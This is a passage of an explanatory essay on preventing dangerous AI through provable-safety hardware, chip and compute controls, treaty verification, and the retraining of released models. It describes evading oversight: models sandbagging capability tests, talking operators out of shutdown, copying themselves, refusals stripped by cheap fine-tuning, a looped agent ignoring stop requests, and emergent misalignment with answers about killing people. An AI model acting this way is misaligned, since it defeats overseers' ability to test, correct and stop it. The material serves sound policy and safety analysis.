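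They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. With the proposed infrastructure in place, the design program would produce only designs proved harmless, and the GPUs would run only certified programs. DNA synthesis machines and drones would require proofs of their own. The attackers would have to get past every barrier, so safety wouldn't depend entirely on the GPU check.

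More controversially, as they acknowledge, Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed programs will mostly not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Networks would still do the learning, but other tools would then extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because neural networks' advantage is in how they learn, and other kinds of program can run just as fast once the learning is over.

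So far the evidence for this is only small-scale. In 2024 Michaud and colleagues, again including Tegmark, tried to turn small trained networks into Python automatically, and succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro also raise the possibility that an AI might have to be at least as intelligent as a person to write down everything it knows as code, in which case the method would arrive after the systems it was meant to control.

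They call their approach the only path to controllable AI, based on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every situation described by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, they argue, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is nearly right for a computer with a known design, though the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to write. The argument is weaker for the physical world. If the axioms describe the world only roughly, they may allow a violation that never occurs in reality. A property proved from such axioms can also fail in reality.

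### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, makes the dependence on a description of the world explicit. It divides a safety guarantee into three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
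- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A warehouse robot, for example, might move at up to 1.5 metres a second, react to a person in 0.2 seconds and then take one second to brake to a stop. The world model also includes a maximum walking speed for people of 2 metres a second. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches someone. In the 1.2 seconds before it stops, the robot travels 1.05 metres and the person at most 2.4, so a robot that brakes whenever anyone comes within 3.5 metres meets the specification. A computer could check this easy proof instantly.

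The proof applies only to people who walk. Someone running towards the robot at 4 metres a second covers 4.8 metres before it stops, and may be hit. The proof is still valid, but its world model wrongly assumed that nobody runs.

### What researchers have proved about AI

Proofs about neural networks exist, but they cover either small networks or narrow claims. In 2017 Katz and colleagues examined 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 hidden units and, judging by its layout, about 13,000 parameters. They proved several properties, such as that one of a network's scores stays within a limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They also found counterexamples to other properties. Verification tools have since improved enough for their annual competition to include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For that network,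 the tools check whether tiny changes to one particular picture can change its label.

Language models are harder to prove safe. Running a network on every possible input would prove how it behaves, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^50 possible prompts of just ten fragments. Gross and colleagues (2024) studied very small transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. They found that shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the model worked.

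| System | Size | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of code | The code does what its specification requires |
| Collision-avoidance networks | About 13,000 parameters each | Limits on the advice over a range of flight conditions |
| VGG-16 | About 138 million parameters | One picture keeps its label after tiny changes |
| Number-picking transformers | A single layer | A minimum level of accuracy |

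Frontier models are far larger than VGG-16. In January 2026, Russell spoke of networks with 10 trillion parameters, some 70,000 times as many. Faster verifiers alone wouldn't be enough to prove such networks safe, because even the VGG-16 proofs concern a single output for a known picture. Proving that a coding agent will do no serious harm over a week of work would require a world model and a specification that nobody has written.

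### What the specification would say

Russell wants developers to prove that their systems stay within behavioural red lines. One red line he named in his testimony is that a system must not copy itself to other computers. Part of this rule is easy to formalise. Suppose a model's parameters take up a terabyte. If the program around the model never lets it send out more than a gigabyte a day, the model can't send out a full, uncompressed copy of itself in less than 1,000 days. The proof that the program enforces this limit covers only the code that counts the bytes, so nobody needs to understand the network.

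The rule has loopholes. A compressed copy would take less time, and if the parameters are already public, the model would only have to persuade someone to download them. But each of these loopholes can be described, and a stricter specification could close some of them.

"Defers to humans" is much harder to write down. A specification might require that the system never take an action that the people in charge would object to if they understood it. Who is in charge, what they would object to and whether they understand are facts about people, so the proof would need a world model that included those facts. The specification would also have to cover cases where the people in charge disagree, change their minds or act under threat.

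Another attempt would use the assistance game itself as the specification. If the code were readable, a developer could prove that the program updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. This proof would be useful, but Carey's robot would pass despite the wrong sign in its reward function, and so would a fixed-goal system, whose prior gives one goal all the probability. To exclude the fixed-goal system, the specification would have to define which priors are acceptable, requiring at least that they give some probability to what people really want. Nobody can confirm that a prior does so without a description of possible preferences broad enough to include people's real ones.

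| Rule | What the proof must describe | What a system could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop within a second of a signed order | The program and its clock | Talk the operator out of sending the order |
| Send out at most a gigabyte a day | The program and its connections | Persuade someone to download a public copy |
| Defer to humans | The program, the people and what they want | Unclear until someone defines the rule |

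The main weakness of this proposal as a way to stop fixed-goal systems is that the rules developers could prove compliance with today don't forbid a fixed goal. A machine that enforced a ban on self-copying would still run the coffee robot's software, even if the robot disabled its off switch, as long as the software didn't copy itself. The ban would be useful, since a dangerous system that can't copy itself is easier to contain, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from building a fixed-goal system.

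A safety proof could also cover the program that runs a neural network without covering the network itself. To a computer, the network's parameters are data, and the program mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. A proof that this program never writes outside its memory holds for every network it might load, from a spam filter to a fixed-goal agent. The hardware would therefore have to require a proof about the program and its parameters together, and detect when a program was running a neural network without appearing to.

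### When the world doesn't match the model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about real events is only as good as the match between the symbols and those events. For example, nobody has a model of human biology accurate enough to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, and nobody could collect the detailed measurements such a model would need. He doesn't expect advances in AI to remove these obstacles soon.

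Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a formal description of a physical system is an approximation, and list bounding the errors as an open research problem. Engineers often deal with such errors by assuming the worst. The warehouse robot's designers could assume that people move at 10 metres a second, close to a top sprinter's speed. But the robot would have to brake whenever anyone came within about 13 metres, and in a busy warehouse it would hardly move. For the DNA sequence, it isn't clear what the worst assumption would be, other than that every sequence is dangerous, which would mean refusing them all.

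Dickson's objection seems right about the bioweapon scenario, at least for the stage where software has to prove a design harmless. It has less force against rules about what happens inside a computer, because engineers build computers to follow a simple model, though the hardware doesn't always follow it perfectly. In 2014 Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of memory could change bits in neighbouring rows, and 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested had the fault. On such a module, a program correctly proved to write only to its own memory could still change another program's.

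### Old chips, opened chips and foreign chips

The proposal does nothing about the chips people already own. Researchers who want to pause AI training face the same difficulty, but William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, thinks it is manageable. He told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that AI chips are expensive capital goods, so businesses record them when they buy them, write them off against tax and resell them. He thinks a government could therefore find and register the vast majority.

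That reply works better for a limit on training than for Russell's check. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips for months, so a few unregistered ones hardly matter. Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer, and a developer with a small unregistered stock could do it without proving the model safe. This gap would narrow as old chips failed or became outdated, but that would take years.

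An owner might also open a new chip and disable the check. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys. They concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that a self-disabling chip gives vandals a way to shut down other people's computers. They name Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's Software Guard Extensions as existing examples of secure hardware. In 2018, however, an attack called Foreshadow used software alone to extract protected secrets from Intel's system, including keys that an Intel chip uses to prove it is genuine. Intel issued fixes, but if a superintelligent attacker broke the check, there might be no chance to fix it afterward.

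A state could avoid the check by making its own chips, but according to Nautilus this is hard. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company makes their mirrors. China, which has come closest to an independent supply chain, can build the second-best type of machine but still needs parts from abroad. Fithian thinks a determined superpower that refused to take part could be slowed down a lot, though making it comply would be much harder than reaching an agreement. The factory bottleneck is close to an absolute barrier for a criminal group, but it only delays a government.

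### Who decides what may run

Owners of a type-B machine could not freely write and run their own programs, as computer owners now can. A student with a half-finished program, for example, would have no proof that it was safe and so couldn't run it. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, objected to an earlier generation of such hardware on the same grounds in 2002. He called it "treacherous computing" because the machine would obey its manufacturer instead of its owner.

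Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the requirement only to sufficiently powerful hardware, with specifications that match the risk. A computer could also run unproved programs inside an enclosure proved safe, which would limit their memory, processing power and network access, much as browsers restrict code from websites. The student's program would run normally there, but a large AI system wouldn't. Any AI small enough to fit the limits would go unchecked, so the limits would need to fall as small systems became more capable.

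If computers rely on signatures, whoever holds the keys decides which software the world may use, and anyone who steals a key can approve any software. This happened on a smaller scale with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

Proofs remove the need for signing keys, and Russell considers it an important advantage that they need no central authority. Some central control remains, however, because somebody has to choose the specification and put it into the chips, and somebody must be able to change the rules later, since they will contain mistakes. Whoever controls those updates could weaken the rules for a favoured company or ban a rival's software. Meta-contracts with voting rules would spread this power among more people without removing it. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn that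 small groups with too much power become targets for bribery, blackmail and persuasion by AI.

### Russell's position in 2026

Russell has become more committed to the proposal since 2023, when he said only that a solution "might be found" in hardware. On 29 January 2026 he took questions from members of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which he leads. Stellar Moments' summary of the session, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), reports that he had consulted hardware and internet architects, cybersecurity experts and specialists in formal methods, and found them "reasonably optimistic from the technical and organizational point of view". He also expected the checks to block ordinary malware, which can't carry a proof of safety. ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview by the Estonian public broadcaster, reports that he sees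 a permanent lock built into chips as the only solution to the spread of dangerous open models. It also describes a cryptographic shutdown code that a model couldn't crack, disable or delete while copying itself.

Russell is less hopeful about the AI systems that would have to be proved safe. In the January session, he compared the AI industry to an airline that breeds giant birds to carry passengers and tells the regulator it can offer no guarantees because nobody knows how the birds work. He suggested that training a giant black box may not be a feasible way to build AI that meets people's safety requirements. The following month in New Delhi, he called training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

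The level of safety he has in mind helps explain why he wants proofs. In January he suggested limiting the risk of human extinction to perhaps one chance in 100 million a year. Testing can't establish a risk anywhere near that low, because by the 3/n rule it would take about 300 million years of operation without an accident.

His later statements focus on approval before release. In a Guardian column in June, summarised in AInauten's *stuart russell fordert ki lizenzen vor dem chernobyl moment der frontier modelle*, he called for licences and minimum safety standards before companies build and release frontier systems. In September he responded to Amodei's proposal to slow down by writing that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and received a certificate, and that it is acceptable for this to take more than a year (InternetUA, *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати*,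 2026). He told NDTV that he wanted "a barrier across the track" instead of marshals waving flags to slow the cars (*On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*).

A certificate of this kind could use the simpler of his two mechanisms. A regulator could sign each system it approved, and chips could block the rest, years before anyone had written a useful safety proof. That would bring back the licensing authority he hoped to avoid in 2023, and the regulator would still have to judge systems by today's imperfect tests and audits.

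## Controlling the chips needed to train a system

Licences and safety proofs both require someone to judge a system. Governments could instead use the chip bottleneck to limit how much computing power a developer can gather. Such a limit applies whatever the system's goal, so it stops careful and reckless developers alike. In the earlier example, cutting the number of developers able to build a dangerous system from 50 to 10 reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 64 to 18 per cent.

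### Why chips are a point of control

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why computing power, or compute, is easier to control than data or algorithms:

- Large amounts are detectable. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, which draw megawatts of power and need industrial cooling.
- Sellers can exclude a buyer, because chips are physical goods that nobody can download.
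- Inspectors can quantify compute by counting chips and multiplying by their speed and running time.
- Very few firms make the chips.

Several stages of chip production depend on one or a few firms, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to fast memory. Only three firms make that memory.

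Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform at most about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 29,000 chips.

### The tools, and which of them exist

The simplest tools are a register of large clusters and a duty to report large training runs. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, and training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU still requires developers to notify it of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California places duties on developers who exceed 10^26 FLOP. These rules depend on companies reporting honestly.

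A developer can also rent chips from a cloud provider. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers check the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models with potential for misuse. A customer could still split the work among several providers, so the checks would work better if providers compared records.

Export controls are the most developed tool. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. It announced much wider controls in January 2025 and withdrew them in May. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip more powerful than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. So governments can loosen these controls long before technical progress makes them obsolete.

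Location verification would help to enforce export controls. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the key is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be slow. Someone with a stolen key could also answer on behalf of a chip that is somewhere else. By December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location.

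Other designs limit what a chip can do. Metered licensing lets a chip perform a set number of operations, then stops it until it receives a new signed licence. An allow-list lets a chip exchange data only with named chips, which caps the size of a cluster. The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes both in *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human. He thinks current chips have the hardware for a first version, since phones and some laptops use similar features to block unapproved software.

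| Tool | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls | In force in the United States, with frequent changes |
| Duties above a compute threshold | In force in the EU and California |
| Register of large clusters | US requirement ended in 2025; now a proposal |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | US rule proposed in 2024 |
| Location verification | Early, optional software |
| Metered licences and allow-lists | Designs that build on existing chip features |
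| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A design, with some components on sale |

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design, the FlexHEG, combines several of these tools. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this "guarantee processor", which can encrypt the data, count operations and sign statements about what the chip has done.

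To check a limit on training compute, the guarantee processors in a cluster would each count their own chip's work and combine the totals. They could certify that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure, the data or the model. They could also enforce the limit by stopping the run. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

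The rules would be in software, so whoever controlled them, perhaps the chip's owner or a group of states voting together, could change them. A chip that missed a regular update, perhaps every three months, would stop working. Unlike a proof-checking computer, a FlexHEG could enforce a simple compute limit without anyone first defining safe behaviour.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEGs could eventually block risky architectures or training methods above a low compute limit. A government could then, in principle, allow large training runs only for designs that defer to people. But someone would first have to work out which training methods reliably produce deference. The devices could also run capability tests during training, but developers might train models to underperform on those tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

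The hardware is unfinished. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends pursuing offline licences and fixed sets of chips in parallel. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. In a companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne also consider changes to firmware or software and retrofitted hardware. Retrofitting matters because millions of chips already in use lack a FlexHEG's protective case.

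### Checking a declared data centre

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for governments to build an "off switch" for AI. They would develop the ability to halt frontier training everywhere, even before they agree to use it. Rival states could rely on the switch only if each knew that the others weren't training in secret.

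Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper published by the research organisation RAND, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of compute are what the owner says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses. At a data centre they know about, they could proceed like this:

1. They count the chips and compare the total with sales records.
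2. The owner declares every job the chips have run and keeps snapshots of each model during training.
3. The inspectors pick stretches of training at random, start from one snapshot and repeat the calculation on computers they trust. The result should match the next snapshot.
4. Power meters and devices that tap the network between chips show whether the declared jobs account for all the work done.

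Repeating a small sample of the declared work can be enough to catch a false declaration. If 5 per cent of the declared stretches are false, 60 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The power and network readings help detect jobs that the owner left out. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s could have done 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, but its declared jobs add up to only 2.5 × 10^25. The missing 10^25 operations would be enough for a training run at the EU's threshold. A 10 per cent error in the estimate of total work could hide a run of 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so the method is much better at enforcing a high threshold than a low one.

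Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. They judged their readiness in July 2025:

| Layer | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Some versions common, but not yet adequate for verification | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Unbuilt or untested | Working out from the traffic what the chips ran |
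| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Unbuilt or untested | Data and code designed to fool the check |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Fairly simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check its findings |

Baker and colleagues are more cautious than Aguirre about on-chip features. A feature that protects a cooperative owner from thieves may not stop an owner with physical access to the chip and a government's resources. They expect determined states to be able to get around the technical layers until those improve.

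That leaves people as the most usable source of evidence, especially against large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden run has a 1 in 200 chance of reporting it. A project with 1,000 such people has a 99 per cent chance of being exposed, while one with 50 has a 22 per cent chance. A state could lower both figures by punishing informers.

Inspections also put trade and military secrets at risk. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without exposing those secrets. In an earlier report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. In May 2026 MIRI published a survey of how information might leak from a data centre and of defences operators could add to existing buildings.

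### Finding an undeclared one

Inspectors can examine only the data centres they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones could both work with current technology, since inspectors could halt production or cut a building's power as a last resort. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to an owner, but had identified the buildings that housed only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million. That million is a rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster, and is more than 30 times as many chips as the 10^26 FLOP run needs.

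Satellite images are good for finding large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

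Electricity records have the same problem. Pilz and Heim estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power day and night, so a large load alone doesn't identify an AI cluster.

These limits assume that owners aren't trying to hide their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an owner might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put them under the sea, and how well heat, sound and cameras might reveal them. The figure of 10,000 rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

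### How quickly a threshold loses its meaning

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a fixed compute threshold covers fewer and fewer dangerous training runs. If a capability first takes C FLOP and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it takes C/r^t after t years. A capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^23 after five years if the requirement fell threefold each year, and about 1.3 × 10^22 if it fell sixfold.

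Researchers disagree widely about r. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which is a nearly threefold fall each year. They measured only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

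Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability equals k log F + b, where F is its training compute, k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, with a single recipe for each family. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But the three families gave different values of k, and the plausible range for the yearly factor runs from 1 (no fall) to 50.

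MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how little compute a later developer needs to match an earlier model. This measure is more relevant here because a non-complying developer can copy published methods and train on the outputs of better models. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed typically fell sixteenfold a year by one way of averaging and about sixtyfold by another. In one comparison, a Chinese model from the Qwen family outperformed another model released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute.

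In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suggested that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. The estimates without them were still 16× and 44× a year, and the critic withdrew the suggestion. The critic still objected that the method gave very different rates at different levels of capability, and that recent models are more likely to have been trained for the tests. The post's final estimate, which also takes other work into account, is about twentyfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess as tenfold.

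| Estimate | Yearly fall | Stated range | 10^26 FLOP after three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× | 5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI newsletter | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10^23 | 10^21 |
| MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^19 |

After five years at the threefold rate, the run would need about 120 H100s for 100 days. At the sixfold rate, it would need four H100s for the same 100 days. At the twentyfold rate, a single chip could finish in less than a day, which is hard to believe and suggests such a fast decline can't last.

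Some evidence also suggests that the fall is slower at smaller scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with an older design, the LSTM. At the performance level of a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, the total efficiency gain was only about eightfold, but it grew quickly with scale. If later improvements follow the same pattern, small developers benefit less from them than large ones, and the five-year figures are too pessimistic. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the results for frontier models are extrapolated across at least five orders of magnitude.

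Hardware is also improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If both trends continue for five years, training an equally capable system would then cost about $150,000 at the threefold rate and $5,000 at the sixfold rate. AI systems that automate AI research could make the cost fall even faster.

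A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the strictest would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. A regulator can instead slow the research that reduces the compute needed for training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including ways to find covert projects. But research limits would probably be harder to enforce than chip limits, because an idea for a better algorithm can be sent in an email and doesn't need a large, visible facility.

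### Smuggling, scattered training and domestic chips

Grunewald and Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. Supporters of tighter controls reply that governments have barely tried to track chips. A register that tracked each chip from the factory to a known building, with regular location checks, would make a large diversion much easier to notice, but it would help less if a few dozen chips went missing in transport.

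A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. Training normally requires chips to exchange data constantly, which is why companies put them in one building. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. In 2024, Prime Intellect used such a method to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token, which is far less than frontier models use.

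Scattering the chips makes them harder to spot by satellite, because 29,000 H100s split across 100 places would mean only 290 in each. But the developer would still have to buy just as many chips, so a good chip register would catch a scattered run that satellites missed. Scattering also requires more buildings and involves more people who might reveal the run.

A country that makes its own chips can avoid both export controls and foreign inspectors. Huawei already sells AI chips made in China, though China still lacks the best manufacturing equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. A known factory poses a political problem, because other governments need permission to inspect it. Export controls may make the problem worse by giving China a reason to build its own industry, though they also gain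 time by keeping chips out.

### The cost to everyone else

Aguirre argues that a handful of large companies would bear nearly all the burden of these rules if the threshold were high, and that inspectors would need only usage figures, not access to data or models. He would start with caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a system and 10^20 operations a second for running one.

Regulation becomes more burdensome as the threshold falls. At the sixfold rate, a rule that first covered clusters of 29,000 H100s would have to cover clusters of just four H100s within five years. Universities, hospitals and small firms would then need licences for ordinary work, and inspectors would have far more sites to visit. Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and may eventually stop being useful.

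Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. They also point out that export controls block harmless buyers in a listed country along with dangerous ones, and that reliable checks on how chips are used might allow more sales to the harmless buyers.

### Which developers it stops, and for how long

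Chip controls work best on companies that buy chips openly, have well-known data centres and employ thousands of people. These are also the developers most likely to cut corners under competition. Chip controls could restrain them as long as governments are willing to enforce the controls and dangerous training still needs a large cluster.

How long chip controls can hold back a developer willing to hide depends mainly on how quickly the compute needed for training falls. The table shows how many years pass before a cluster of a given size can complete, in 100 days, a training run that initially took 10^26 FLOP.

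| Hidden cluster | 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 H100s | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 H100s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

A large state might already be able to hide the first of these clusters, so the controls would delay the state by at most a year unless inspectors could also account for its chips. A criminal group or a small company could afford the last one, but would have to wait roughly two to five years. If the dangerous capability first required 10^27 FLOP, each wait would be about two years longer at the threefold rate and nine months longer at the twentyfold rate.

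All these figures are for training a system from scratch. A developer who starts from someone else's published model needs far less compute and might never come near a threshold.

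## Retraining a released model

Limits on training from scratch do little to stop a developer who downloads a finished model and changes it. Several companies publish their models' weights. A published model may defer to people because its makers trained it to, but anyone with a copy can run it and train it further.

### Why more training can undo deference

Training adjusts a model's weights a little at each step to make some outputs more likely. Developers of a chatbot usually train it first to predict text, which takes most of the computing power and gives it most of its knowledge. In a second stage, called fine-tuning, they train it on much less data to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and stop when told. Nothing makes these later adjustments permanent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin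 "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities and rarely changes them. If deference is part of such a wrapper, more training could remove the deference without reducing the model's skill at planning and persuasion.

Fine-tuning is cheap because it uses so little text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Each model took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost about $35,000. O'Brien and colleagues used about 305 million tokens and ran two GPUs for about 17 hours when they tried to break the safeguards on models of the same size. At the same hourly price, that would cost about $60.

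The difference is greater for larger models. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token and took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. Retraining it on 300 million tokens would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 could do that much computation in a little over a day, though the model is too large to fit in one chip's memory. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 250,000 times higher than the retraining figure.

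### Removing refusals and installing a goal

Plenty of evidence shows that people can remove a model's refusals. Russell (2023) told a US Senate forum in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that doing this to open models was "trivially easy". O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the methods meant to prevent it and found that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer could consistently undo them.

A model that refuses nothing is not yet a fixed-goal system. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI made without the usual training to refuse. The model scored 7 per cent on the paper's measure of misalignment because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, for example by suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general hostility. A model like this does what people ask, so it would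 presumably stop when asked.

To turn a released model into a fixed-goal system, a developer would have to give it an aim that it pursued in every setting, for days or weeks, even when its owner objected. The evidence that fine-tuning can do this is much weaker. The hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, come fairly close, but they are tendencies in conversation, not long-term plans. Tice and colleagues describe how language models form goals as understudied.

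A developer may not need to train the goal into the weights. ChaosGPT's builder wrote the goals into a program that ran the model in a loop. A model that does not refuse requests could do the planning for such a program, and the program could ignore any request to stop. How long the system kept pursuing its goals would then depend on the model's capability.

### How narrow training changes broad behaviour

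The best evidence that a little retraining can change a model's general character comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers about killing people and taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A version trained on secure code did not give such answers.

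The size of the effect depends on the questions. About 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had chosen for their interesting answers, but only 6 per cent on the 48 questions it had fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Misalignment also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers, and in models that had never had safety training. In a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment.

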